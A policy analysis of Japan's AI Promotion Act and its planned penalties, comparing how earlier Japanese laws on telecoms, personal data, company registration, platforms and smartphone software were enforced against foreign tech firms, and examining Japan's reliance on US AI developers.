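# Japan's AI law revision and its reach over US developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic

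## Japan's 2025 AI law and what it cannot compel

On 27 November 2026 a Japanese government panel outlined a bill that would let the state punish advanced AI providers that refuse its demands. The leading providers are American, and Jiji Press (2026), in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, reported that the panel apparently had in mind OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to the Diet, Japan's parliament.

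The bill would amend the AI Promotion Act of 2025, Japan's first comprehensive law on artificial intelligence. The Act's main purpose, as its full title suggests, is to get more AI built and used in Japan. It also lets the government investigate harm caused by AI and advise the companies involved, but it contains no penalties and gives officials no way to make a company answer them. A draft that the panel's working group discussed on 18 November would add penalties only for companies, including those abroad, that disobeyed an order or a demand for a report, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), an article on a small Japanese news site.

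### Binding rules proposed, guidelines chosen

*責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (殿村, 岡田 and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides dated February 2024, proposed binding rules before the Act was passed. It sketched a "Basic Act on the Promotion of Responsible AI" aimed at frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. The lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Jun Okada wrote it with two other lawyers and Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University. All five worked with the AI project team of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party.

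Under the proposal, the state would designate certain developers based on the scale and purpose of their models. Each would owe seven duties, adapted from voluntary commitments that 15 companies had made in the United States. Developers would have to test their models for safety in high-risk areas, with outsiders taking part, and share what they learned about risks with other companies and the government. They would also have to protect unreleased weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and encourage third parties to find and report weaknesses. The remaining duties are to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, publish what a model can and cannot do, and promote research on the risks to society. The statute would state these duties in general terms and leave the details to industry standards. Developers would report regularly to the state or to a body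 such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, and after a breach or an incident, officials could demand further reports and inspect premises. Fines or criminal penalties would back the duties. The proposal leaves open the amounts and whether the law should cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

Their case for compulsion rested on a prediction of what would happen if Japan alone had no such law. An American developer might well share information with Tokyo voluntarily while nothing was wrong. Once something went wrong, it would deal first with the American and European authorities, which had legal powers over it, and Japan would learn less, and later, while the damage spread. Another of their concerns was that models from developers in countries outside the international frameworks might come into use in Japan without the government knowing anything about the models' training data or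 security.

The party took a softer line. Its April 2024 white paper, 自民党's *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略* (2024), put voluntary action first, with "soft law" (guidelines without legal force) and as little hard law as possible. A government paper from May 2024, AI戦略チーム's *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024), still had a section on developers of high-impact, high-risk AI. In August, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida set out principles for a new study group on the question. 工藤's *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* (2024) quotes him as saying that the group should start from guidelines and add measures according to the size of the risk.

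The study group and its parent body, the AI Strategy Council, issued an interim report on 4 February 2025, AI戦略会議・AI制度研究会's *中間とりまとめ* (2025). They had heard 15 witnesses, including Google, Microsoft's Japanese arm and Meta, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. Another witness was Joji Shishido, the University of Tokyo professor who now chairs the working group reviewing the Act. Of the five people who wrote the 2024 proposal, Tonomura and Ikegai sat on the study group and Okada sat on the council, but the report still favored existing laws plus guidelines.

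The members started from the view that Japanese law already dealt with much of the harm. People had used AI to put celebrities' faces into sexual videos, to write a computer virus and to invent a woman in order to cheat victims of money, and the Penal Code covered all three. The report has a table of 14 kinds of risk with the relevant laws beside each. Only the row for people losing control of artificial general intelligence is empty. But a law that covers a risk does not necessarily put a duty on the developer. For cyberattacks, for instance, the table lists the Penal Code's virus offences and the ban on unauthorised access, which are aimed at the person who writes the virus or breaks into the system and do little about the company whose model that person used.

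The members saw arguments for and against penalties. A law with penalties lets the authorities use force, so it is more likely to work. But it takes time to write, because the boundaries of an offence have to be clear, and it can hold back the industry it regulates. Guidelines can keep up with the technology but depend on companies' goodwill. The deciding factor seems to have been the members' belief that Japanese companies take legal compliance so seriously that a new rule might make them more hesitant than they need to be. The members concluded that the state should legislate only where it could not expect companies to act on their own.

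The government also had economic reasons to avoid rules that might deter people from investing in AI or using it. The Cabinet Office's summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, put private investment in AI in 2023 at about $0.7 billion in Japan and $67.2 billion in the United States. Only 9% of individuals in Japan used generative AI, against 46% in the United States. The same summary also included survey figures that favoured regulation, with 13% of Japanese respondents saying existing rules made AI safe to use and 77% saying AI needed regulation. The foreign case for binding rules had also weakened. The 2024 proposal had described the United States as moving towards binding rules, but the new administration revoked the executive order behind that description on 20 January 2025, two weeks before the interim report came out.

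The study group's argument from law-abiding companies was about Japanese companies, but its members observed that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan. They also noted that distance could make it hard to get those companies' cooperation. They wanted foreign providers covered on the same terms as domestic ones and suggested considering an explicit rule for this, with officials working through a company's Japanese branch or representative where it had one. The Act contains no such rule. The members left the questions of cyberattacks and the development of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons for the ministries concerned to study further.

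### The clauses that touch companies

The upper house passed the Act on 28 May 2025, and the government promulgated it on 4 June. Most of it took effect that day. The chapters on a national AI plan and on an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs, took effect on 1 September. All three dates appear in the Cabinet Office (内閣府) briefing *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). In *日本初の「AI 法」が成立* (2026), White & Case lawyers 矢倉, アルバグリ and colleagues contrast the Act with the European Union's AI Act, which imposes broad duties and heavy fines, and see no great break with Japan's earlier policy.

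One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) counts only one of the Act's 28 articles, Article 7, as really addressing companies. Article 7 applies to anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business, which is broad enough to cover OpenAI and Anthropic. In the official English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), such a business "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. Universities and other research bodies (Article 6) and citizens (Article 8) have only to endeavour to cooperate, so the stronger wording for businesses is deliberate. But the Act does not define cooperation, set a deadline for it or specify any consequence for failing to cooperate.

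The Cabinet Office explained its choice of words in January 2025, in notes for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. These notes, 内閣府's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称） 内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025), attribute the stronger duty to businesses' role in bringing research into everyday use. That passage is about the spread of AI and does not mention investigations.

Article 13 requires the state to draw up guidelines in line with international norms. The drafters said non-binding guidelines would suffice because international norms did not oblige states to compel anyone. The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. One Asia Lawyers Group warns its clients against ignoring such documents because, together with older guidance for AI businesses, they set the standard of conduct in practice. This is sound advice for a company that wants good relations with Japanese customers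 and ministries, but the guidelines remain non-binding.

Article 16 is the closest the Act comes to a power of investigation. It requires the state to gather information on how people develop and use AI in Japan and abroad, analyse cases in which wrongful or improper use has infringed citizens' rights and interests, and work out countermeasures. The state must then use the results to give guidance, advice and information to research bodies, businesses and others. These duties all fall on the state, and the article does not require companies to hand anything over. The drafters give modest examples: questionnaires about the use of AI, studies of particular cases, and public warnings.

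Article 25 follows the same pattern. The headquarters may request documents and explanations from ministries, local governments and other public bodies. It may "ask for" cooperation from anyone else only when it finds this particularly necessary. The drafters were thinking of hearings with outside experts.

### AISI and the Hiroshima AI Process

Much of the technical work falls to the AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government set up in February 2024 after Britain and the United States had created similar bodies. AISI prepares guidance on evaluating the safety of AI and exchanges knowledge with its counterparts abroad. In November 2025 a Cabinet Office slide deck, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, described a larger role for it. Until then AISI had offered tools for others to evaluate AI, but in future it would evaluate models itself against the guidelines. Its findings would feed into studies under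 Article 16, and officials would use both to revise the guidelines.

The plan assumes that companies will actively cooperate. AISI can test a released model much as any customer could. It needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or see the developer's own test results, because the Act gives it no right of access.

The Hiroshima AI Process is also voluntary. The G7 governments began it in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, and by the end of that year had agreed on guiding principles for everyone who deals with AI and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. A wider "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions followed in May 2024. The OECD runs the process's reporting scheme, in which developers fill in a common questionnaire on how they apply the code, including their risk assessment and security. The OECD publishes the answers, which gives the Japanese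 government some information about companies it cannot compel to answer questions. But each company decides whether to take part and how much to disclose, and faces no penalty for a vague or incomplete answer.

### When a company declines

The AI Promotion Act provides for guidance and advice, but not for orders to companies. Under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993, guidance is a request that relies on the recipient's voluntary cooperation, and officials may not treat the recipient worse for declining. An order creates a legal duty. The recipient can challenge it in court, and disobeying it is punishable if the statute provides for a penalty.

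In a hypothetical case, criminals use an American developer's model to write software that locks a Japanese hospital's records. Officials open a study under Article 16 and write to the developer to ask how the criminals got round the safeguards, what the company's tests had shown before release, and whether other users have tried the same thing. The developer replies that this information is confidential.

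The officials can write again, citing Article 7, and the headquarters can make its own request under Article 25. The officials can also issue advice based on what they already know. Because Article 16 also covers giving information to others, they can warn hospitals and tell the public what they have found. A company that cares about its reputation in Japan may then reconsider. If it does not, the Act provides no further measures, so officials cannot set a binding deadline, enter an office, seize records, impose a fine or stop the service.

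The AI Promotion Act does not let the government compel a developer to answer its questions, though other Japanese laws do on specific subjects. For example, the Personal Information Protection Commission can demand a report on how a developer handles the personal data of people in Japan, and a developer that refuses can be fined. No comparable power covers the safeguards of an AI model as such.

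The study group thought that a statutory duty has some effect on companies in Japan and abroad even without a penalty. This is easy to believe of a Japanese company that deals with ministries every week. But the group gave no example of a foreign company that had responded to such a duty, and a developer whose staff, servers and regulators are mostly in the United States has less to lose by refusing to comply.

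Article 2 of the Act's supplementary provisions requires the government to review how the law is working, taking account of international trends and other social and economic changes, and to act on the results if it finds this necessary. It sets no deadline. The drafters wrote that the clause was for risks that had not yet appeared, and that the response could include new legislation. On 14 July 2026 the cabinet adopted its second AI Basic Plan, in which, One Asia Lawyers Group noted, it promised to review the country's AI rules, including the Act, actively and constantly. The working group held its first meeting on 28 October.

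## How earlier Japanese laws were extended to foreign technology companies, 2020 to 2025

When the working group first met in October 2026, Japan already had several laws that applied to foreign technology companies. Since 2020 it had used five of them, which cover telecommunications, personal data, company registration, social media and smartphone software. Each law has a connecting factor, the link with Japan that brings a foreign company under it. Under all five, having customers or users in Japan is enough, even if the company has no office there.

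### A representative to receive orders

The Telecommunications Business Act of 1984 covers phone and internet carriers, as well as online services that carry messages between users. For years the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省, "the communications ministry") did not apply the Act's rule on the secrecy of communications to companies that served Japan from abroad with no equipment in the country. Keidanren, Japan's main business federation, objected in 2019 that the location of equipment was a poor reason for treating companies differently. In *電気通信事業法及び日本電信電話株式会社等に関する法律の一部を改正する法律（令和２年法律第30号）の施行に向けた関係省令等について*, the communications ministry justified a change on the grounds that foreign services had suffered large leaks of user data and serious outages. It also said that it could do little to enforce the Act against them, which left users poorly protected and put Japanese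 competitors at a disadvantage.

The main difficulty was delivering orders to companies abroad. A state's power to carry out its law (its enforcement jurisdiction) normally stops at its border, and the ministry feared that serving an order in another country could infringe that country's sovereignty. In May 2020, the Diet therefore passed an amendment requiring foreign providers to name a representative or agent in Japan when they register with the ministry or notify it of their business. The ministry can serve orders on that person, as it would on a domestic company. A company that disobeys an order to improve its business faces a fine of up to ¥2 million, and the ministry can publish the names of companies that break the Act.

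The amendment took effect on 1 April 2021. *外国法人等が電気通信事業を営む場合における電気通信事業法の適用に関する考え方* (総務省, 2021), which the ministry published two months earlier, explains which foreign companies the amendment covers. A company is covered if it clearly intends to serve people in Japan, including foreign visitors. Offering the service in Japanese, accepting payment in yen or advertising in Japan can show this intent. Having a website that people in Japan can access is not enough on its own.

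The ministry had considered a tougher rule requiring every foreign provider to open an office in Japan. It rejected this because the cost could drive companies away, leaving users with less choice, and because the rule might breach international agreements. A representative costs very little by comparison, since a company can name its existing Japanese subsidiary or a local lawyer. 総務省's *規制の事後評価書* (2024), a review of the amendment, assumes that two employees would need half an hour to fill in the form and puts the cost at ¥3,062.

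The same review counted 182 foreign companies among Japan's telecommunications providers at the end of March 2024. In the three years since the amendment took effect, the ministry had found no case that warranted an order against any of them. Consumers had complained about online shopping and charges in online games, but officials saw no clear breach of the Act. The ministry concluded that the rule had a considerable effect, though it admitted it could not measure the effect. Because the ministry had issued no orders, there was no way to know whether a foreign company would obey one. The ministry also used the representatives to notify foreign companies by letter that they had to register under the Companies Act.

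### Personal data and the warning to OpenAI

The extraterritorial clause of the Act on the Protection of Personal Information, Article 171 at the time of the OpenAI case, covers foreign businesses that handle data about people in Japan in connection with offering goods or services to people there. Under an earlier version, the Personal Information Protection Commission, Japan's privacy regulator, could give these businesses guidance and recommendations but not binding orders. The Diet amended the law in June 2020, and since April 2022 the Commission has been able to demand reports from foreign businesses and issue orders to them. A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to ¥100 million. The AI bill would make a similar change from advice to compulsory measures.

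On 1 June 2023, just over a year after gaining these powers, the Commission sent a warning about ChatGPT to two American companies, OpenAI, L.L.C. and OpenAI OpCo, LLC. It published a summary the next day, 個人情報保護委員会 (2023). OpenAI did not yet have an office in Japan. The Commission told it not to acquire sensitive personal data, such as medical histories and criminal records, without the consent of the people concerned, whether or not they had used ChatGPT. It also told OpenAI to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for.

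The Commission used its mildest measure. Atsumi & Sakai's *The first administrative guidance to generative AI platform* (2023) explains that the warning was administrative guidance under Article 147, so OpenAI had no legal duty to follow it. The Commission added that it might act again if it found new concerns. Sakamaki's *Japanese privacy commission's caution about OpenAI indicates shift toward more scrutiny* (2023) noted that the Commission was only the second regulator in the world to act against OpenAI, but called the guidance "only a slap on the hand".

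The case shows that the Commission could directly address an American developer that had no Japanese subsidiary. It is weaker evidence about compliance, because guidance creates no duty to report back publicly. OpenAI was also dealing with privacy regulators elsewhere, including Italy's, which had temporarily blocked ChatGPT that spring, so any later changes to its practices may have had little to do with the Japanese warning.

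### The company register

The Companies Act requires a foreign company that intends to do business in Japan continuously to appoint a representative who lives there and enter itself in the commercial register before it starts. The Ministry of Justice's notice *Do you remember to register a Foreign Company?* states that the representative can be a lawyer who registers their law office's address.

Until 2005 the law also required an office. Legislators dropped that rule as online trade grew but kept the requirements for a representative and registration, according to 松澤's *外国会社とは何か* (2022), a commentary from the NLI Research Institute. Registration matters most to people who want to sue, because the representative's address gives a Japanese court jurisdiction over the company. A person abused on social media, for example, can have court papers delivered to that address instead of overseas.

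Few companies took notice of the duty to register. The Justice Ministry had not enforced it strictly, and a company that ignored it risked a fine of at most ¥1 million, about $7,800 at the exchange rate of early 2022. The company could also face a second fine equal to the registration tax, which is only ¥60,000 for a company with no branch in Japan. DLA Piper's *Tax Ruling about PE Implications of Foreign Company's Registration* (2023) explains that some companies were also reluctant to register because they feared that naming a representative would give them a "permanent establishment" in Japan, a taxable presence that could cost them far more than the fine.

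In 2021 the Justice Ministry began pressing foreign companies to register, after users complained that they could not find a platform's registered address or the name of a representative. On 29 March 2022 the Justice Ministry and the communications ministry wrote to 48 foreign companies, asking them to register or explain why they would not. Morrison Foerster's *Summary Update on Enforcement of Commercial Registration System for Foreign Companies* explains that the ministries found them because all 48 had already notified the communications ministry of their business with customers in Japan under the Telecommunications Business Act.

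Some companies disputed that the duty applied to them. According to NEWS.am, citing the business newspaper Nikkei, they argued that they provided their services over the internet and did not continuously develop a business through bases in Japan. They also thought it was enough to register their Japanese units, which handled work such as marketing. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, told Nikkei in April that it was "not in continuous business in Japan". This was hard to reconcile with the millions of Japanese people who used its services every day, but the Justice Ministry had never officially defined "continuous".

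On 30 June the Justice Ministry asked the Tokyo District Court to fine seven companies. Google registered on 7 July and Microsoft on 11 July, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Google, Microsoft registered in Japan as foreign tech firms* (2022). TikTok followed late that month. By 23 August, the day after a final deadline, 28 of the 48 companies, including Meta and Twitter, had registered or applied to register, according to Jiji Press' *28 foreign IT companies registering in Japan as asked* (2022).

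Of the other 20 companies, the communications ministry said it would seek fines against seven more, and one of the first seven had by then filed its papers. *Facebook parent Meta, TikTok meet deadline to register in Japan* (Free Malaysia Today, 2022), citing Nikkei, reported that the rest told the ministry they would end their telecommunications business in Japan, which released them from the duty to register. That group included six or seven companies, depending on how the ministry counted the late filer.

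In February 2023, the Tokyo tax authorities told an Irish company that ran an online marketplace that having a lawyer in Japan only to receive court papers would not give it a permanent establishment there. The ruling was not binding and addressed only that company's facts, so it did not settle the question for other foreign companies. It also came too late to explain the 2022 registrations. The companies that filed that summer did so while the tax risk was still unclear.

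### Designation by size

The argument over what counted as continuous business took months in 2022. The next two laws avoid that argument by having a regulator name the companies they cover, based on how many people use or post on their services.

The Information Distribution Platform Act, in force since 1 April 2025, deals with defamation and other harmful posts on social media and message boards. It grew out of a study group with the same chair as the AI working group, Joji Shishido. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) can designate a service only if it is large enough, its operator is technically able to remove posts, and it carries more than a slight risk of violating people's rights. For services with user accounts, the size threshold in the ministry's *情報流通プラットフォーム対処法の概要* (2025) is an average of 10 million people posting each month. For boards where people post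 without an account, the ministry counts posts instead.

In their commentary on the amending law (2024), 木村 and 犬飼, two of the officials who drafted it, explain why it applies to companies based on size. Harm spreads faster on a large service, and the same duties could be too heavy for a new or small one. They also foresaw that a company might report false numbers, refuse to report any, or not know them. In these cases the minister may estimate the figure by a reasonable method, such as a survey of internet users in Japan, and designate the company on that basis.

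A designated foreign company must name a representative in Japan. It must also give people a way to request the removal of posts, normally answer within seven days, publish its removal rules and report once a year on how it has applied them. The government takes no part in deciding which posts to remove, and the drafters excluded the company's investigation of each request from the minister's power to demand reports or issue orders.

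For most of these duties, the minister first recommends that the company correct a breach, then orders it to, and the company can be fined only if it disobeys the order. But a company commits an offence as soon as it fails to name a representative or answer a demand for a report. The drafters thought a penalty only for disobeying an order would be too weak for these two duties. Without an address or information, the ministry could hardly enforce the others. The highest fine for a company is ¥100 million. The law also has rules for serving official documents abroad, so that a designation or an order can take legal effect.

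The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications designated the first five companies on 30 April 2025 (*Designation of Large-Scale Specified Telecommunications Service Providers*, 2025). Four were foreign: Google LLC, Meta Platforms, X Corp. and the Singapore company behind TikTok. The ministry designated the foreign companies themselves, not their Japanese subsidiaries. A month later it added Pinterest and three Japanese companies, and in August 2026 four more operators, including those of pixiv and note (INTERNET Watch, *総務省、「pixiv」「note」など情プラ法の「大規模プラットフォーム事業者」に追加、誹謗中傷への迅速な対応など求める*, 2026).

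In March 2026, five companies, including Google and Meta, said they complied with the law, according to Jiji Press' *Survey Shows Transparency Gap among Social Media* (2026). All nine companies then subject to the law published their annual reports by the end of May, but some appeared to have left out required items. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications demanded explanations. Google, X, Meta and two Japanese companies, Dwango and Shonan Seibu Home, confirmed the gaps and said that for technical reasons they could not fix all of them straight away. On 24 July the ministry issued its *Recommendations, etc. Concerning Violations of the Publication Obligations Stipulated in Article 28* (2026).

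According to a slide from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省), the ministry wanted corrections to the published reports, changes to ensure that the next ones were complete, and further reports on progress. The earliest deadline was 31 August, and some of the progress reports were due every three months from 30 October. The foreign companies answered the ministry's questions, as the law required. Those questions concerned facts that anyone could check against a published document. An AI developer's answer about unpublished safety tests would be harder to check.

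The smartphone law, in full the Act on Promotion of Competition for Specified Smartphone Software, also applies only to designated companies. The Diet passed it on 12 June 2024 to reduce Apple's and Google's control over the software that people need to use a phone. Clifford Chance's *New Japanese ex ante regulations on mobile software* (2024) explains that the law covers what these companies do in Japan with four kinds of software: operating systems, app stores, browsers and search engines. The Japan Fair Trade Commission, the competition regulator, assesses each kind separately, and the threshold for designation is 40 million monthly users in Japan.

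In March 2025 the regulator designated Google LLC for all four kinds and Apple Inc. for all but search, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act Grows its Guidelines*. It also designated iTunes K.K., the Apple subsidiary that helps run the App Store in Japan, so the regulator can deal with a company in Japan as well as the American parent over that store. The law's prohibitions took effect on 18 December 2025. They ban companies from keeping rival app stores off a phone's operating system, for example, though a company may justify some restrictions on grounds such as security.

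The regulator can investigate, order a company to stop a violation and impose a surcharge. For certain violations, the surcharge is 20% of the company's turnover in Japan from the goods or services concerned, or 30% for a repeat offence, whereas the other four laws set fixed maximum fines. Apple opened iPhones in Japan to rival app stores and outside payment systems when the law took full effect, and Google also announced changes, both without an order from the regulator. The US government's objections to the law did not delay it.

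The table gives the main provisions of each law, with article numbers for the personal information law as they stood in June 2023.

| Law | Link with Japan | Main duties | Sanctions | Use against foreign companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications Business Act, amended 2020 | Clear intention to serve people in Japan | Register or notify (Arts. 9, 16); name a domestic representative | Improvement order (Art. 29); fine of up to ¥2 million for disobeying it; publication of violations | 182 foreign providers by March 2024, no orders |
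| Act on the Protection of Personal Information, amended 2020 | Handling data on people in Japan in connection with offering goods or services there (Art. 171) | Follow the rules on personal data, including consent for sensitive data | Guidance (Art. 147); recommendation and order (Art. 148); fine of up to ¥100 million for disobeying an order | Guidance to OpenAI, June 2023 |
| Companies Act | Continuous business in Japan | Appoint a resident representative (Art. 817); register (Arts. 818, 933) | Fine of up to ¥1 million (Art. 976); further fine equal to the registration tax (Art. 979) | 48 companies approached in 2022; 28 registered or applied by 23 August |
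| Information Distribution Platform Act, 2025 | Designation by number of people posting or of posts (Art. 20) | Name a representative (Art. 21); handle removal requests and publish reports (Arts. 22–28) | Demand for a report (Art. 29); recommendation and order (Art. 30); fine of up to ¥100 million (Art. 37) | Recommendations to Google, X and Meta, July 2026 |
| Smartphone software competition law, 2025 | Designation by number of users, for each kind of software | Avoid banned conduct (Arts. 5–9); take required measures (Arts. 10–13) | Order to stop; surcharge of 20% of relevant turnover for certain violations | Apple and Google designated, March 2025 |

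### Why the companies complied

The fines alone can hardly explain why foreign technology companies registered in Japan in 2022. One million yen was trivial for Google or Microsoft, and registering carried a tax risk that might have cost more. Even the ¥100 million fine in the platform law is roughly what Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in per minute in 2024. But the timing suggests that enforcement mattered. Google registered a week after the Justice Ministry went to court, and Meta dropped its argument that it had no continuous business in Japan after discussions with the ministry. A legal department might also worry more about liability than about the fine. The Companies Act forbids an unregistered foreign company to do business in Japan continuously, and anyone who does such business on its behalf, including an employee, shares liability for what it owes under those deals.

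Publicity is an equally plausible explanation for the registrations. The press named Google, Meta and Twitter among the 48 companies, and all three registered or applied. An application to fine any of them would have been national news. But they also had more users in Japan than most of the others, more to lose there and more staff to handle the paperwork. The ministry's threat of fines, the press coverage and the final deadline all fell within about five months and applied to the same companies, so their effects cannot be separated.

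Having a local office seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Meta had a Japanese subsidiary and still resisted, and some companies treated their local units as a reason the parent did not need to register. An office does give officials someone to meet and, if necessary, something to inspect or seize. The companies may have considered this in 2022, but none of them said so.

Companies probably complied in large part because they wanted to stay in the Japanese market. The six or seven that gave up their telecommunications business seem to have decided that Japan, or at least this part of its market, was not worth the trouble. It is unclear how many of them stopped serving Japanese customers and how many only changed their legal status. The larger companies all stayed. Registration cost them little, apart from the tax risk, and did not require them to change their products.

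The smartphone law did require that, and Apple and Google changed their products. This is the best evidence that a foreign company will accept a costly rule in Japan. The law is also the only one of the five with a penalty that grows with turnover, and this surcharge may have influenced the companies. But both also earn a great deal from Japanese phone users, and both had already made similar changes in the European Union, which made it cheaper to do the same in Japan. Japan has not tried the same rule with a small fine, so nobody can say how much difference the surcharge made.

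## Japan's dependence on US models and its requests to foreign developers, 2025 to 2026

Apple and Google accepted a costly law in Japan partly because they wanted to keep their Japanese customers. OpenAI and Anthropic want customers there too, but Japan also needs their models because none of its own match them. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the government asked OpenAI to change a video generator, asked X to restrict a chatbot, and sought access to an Anthropic model with help from the US Treasury. It could not compel the company to act in any of these cases.

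### How much Japan relies on foreign AI

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), a white paper dated 19 May, treats Japan's dependence on foreign AI as a fact. It describes the problem industry by industry but does not estimate the share of American models.

Foreign companies lead in self-driving cars with systems in which a single AI model turns camera images directly into driving commands. These systems improve as they collect more data on the road, so an early leader tends to stay ahead. Tesla has been training its software in Japan, Waymo is gathering data for a robotaxi service in Tokyo, and a Japanese carmaker is due to sell cars with software from the British company Wayve in fiscal 2027. Japanese developers mostly still use older, rule-based systems. The party feared that the country's carmakers would become dependent on a foreign supplier. It saw a similar risk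 in software that gathers a company's scattered records into a form AI can use, a market that a few foreign companies are coming to dominate.

The civil service will soon be a large user of AI. The Digital Agency has built Gennai, a set of AI tools for officials that includes a chatbot, drafting help, and specialized applications for government work. In slides from February 2026, the agency quoted an instruction from Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi to open Gennai to more than 100,000 staff from May. By the time of the white paper, the plan was to give about 180,000 staff across all ministries access in the first half of the fiscal year.

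The party presented Gennai as a way for the government to choose among AI models without relying too heavily on any one company. This protects ministries if a single supplier fails or raises its prices, but it helps less if the best models all come from the same country.

Private companies have been slower to adopt AI. The proportion with a policy of actively using generative AI is about half that in the United States, Europe or China, according to the party, and fewer than one in ten companies with under 100 employees use AI at all. Many of those that use it do so only for writing or looking things up. For now, losing access to an American model might often be only an inconvenience for a Japanese business. The party wants businesses of every size to rebuild their work around AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. If they do so with American models, an interruption will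 harm them much more.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, spoke to the party's AI subcommittee on 29 October 2025 about the company's plans to sell its products in Japan and work with Japanese companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, addressed the same subcommittee in March 2026. So Japanese politicians had little trouble getting the developers to talk to them when the subject was business or the future of the technology. OpenAI Japan and Anthropic Japan, the two companies' local arms, gave their views to the government's working group in November 2026.

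### Japanese models and the money behind them

Japan also has its own developers. The telecommunications group NTT makes a language model called tsuzumi, which it described to the subcommittee in November 2025 as purely Japanese and cheap to run. Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, and SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, also develop models.

The government's largest investment is a Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry project with a budget of ¥387.3 billion for fiscal 2026, or about $2.5 billion at ¥155 to the dollar. The ministry is to develop a general model that handles text, images and other kinds of data and can serve as a base for robots in many industries. The party wants the project to produce an AI agent platform by 2027 that matches the top models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used overall measure. By 2029 the system should be able to carry out real-world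 tasks, including specialised work.

The 2027 target is very ambitious. Private investors in the United States put more than 25 times the project's annual budget into AI in 2023 alone, and American developers have kept advancing since. The party also did not specify whether it meant the top models of 2026 or those of 2027, which matters a great deal because models improve so quickly.

The party's slogan was "AI sovereignty", by which it meant keeping enough control, bargaining power and ability to operate in an emergency, without total self-sufficiency or total dependence. Japan would secure its own data, computing power and models for defence, critical infrastructure, public administration and advanced research, and freely use good foreign technology elsewhere. Even in defence, some command systems might have to connect with an ally's software, but Japan should control where it stores sensitive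 data and who can see it.

The other half of the strategy is to make other countries depend on Japan. Japanese companies hold 28% of the world market for chip-making equipment, second only to American companies, and 53% of the market for the main semiconductor materials. Their share is 78% for photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. The party hoped to use such strengths to gain influence. But AI developers depend on these products only indirectly, through the advanced chips in their data centres, so a government could not easily use them as leverage to find out why a model's safeguards failed.

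Japan hopes to compete mainly in applied AI, such as robots and systems for particular industries. Many of these will run on general models built by others. The party therefore treated the safety of those models as one of Japan's own problems. Naoto Ikegai, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal for binding rules, had made the same point to a government panel on 9 April, according to Cabinet Office (内閣府) minutes. He argued that Japan's whole strategy depended on being able to trust core technology from home and abroad. If he is right, a strategy that accepts foreign models gives Japan more reason to question their developers.

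### Sora 2 and the anime clips

OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, less than a month after the AI Promotion Act came fully into force. It turned a written description into a high-definition video with sound, and people soon used it to make clips with characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball, One Piece and other Japanese series. The Cabinet Office asked OpenAI on 6 October to prevent copyright infringement. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, announced the request on 10 October, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025).

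The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, described the government's requests in more detail on television (The Japan Times, 2025). OpenAI had left it to copyright holders to ask for their characters to be kept out, and the government wanted it to get permission first. The government had also asked for a way for copyright holders to request the deletion of content. Taira added that there should be some means of paying them when their characters appeared on the platform.

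Article 16 of the Act, which lets officials study a case of harm and give advice, came up only as a threat. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* reports that politicians mentioned it as a step the government could take next. The request came from the intellectual property side of the Cabinet Office, and the press did not report that officials had opened an Article 16 study. A request under the Act would have made little practical difference, since OpenAI could have declined that without penalty too.

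OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly acknowledged the copyright issue, but the company had not yet formally replied to Japan when heise online published *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*. The ruling party later wrote in the white paper that approaches from the government and the party had led foreign companies to make certain improvements, but it did not name the companies or list the improvements. The passage begins with a foreign video generator whose output resembled famous Japanese works, which could be Sora 2 or Seedance 2.0, a Chinese video model. TikTok's Japanese arm reported on Seedance to the party's subcommittee on 26 February 2026.

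It is hard to tell how much the Japanese government contributed to any improvement by OpenAI. Sora 2 caused a backlash among copyright holders shortly after its release, and OpenAI had commercial and legal reasons to calm them regardless of what the government did. Japanese companies had seldom gone to court over AI and copyright, as the party noted, while lawsuits and licensing deals were becoming common abroad.

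The government's next step was a code, also voluntary, for developers of generative AI, including foreign ones that offer services for Japan. An expert panel largely approved the draft, which is based on the AI Promotion Act, in 2026. According to Japan Today's *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, the government would ask developers to publish an outline of the programs they use to collect data online and to avoid pirate sites. A copyright holder who finds a suspiciously similar work online and is preparing to sue could ask whether the original was in the training data. There is no penalty for ignoring the code, but a company that does not follow it should explain why. Companies would not have to disclose trade secrets or security-related information.

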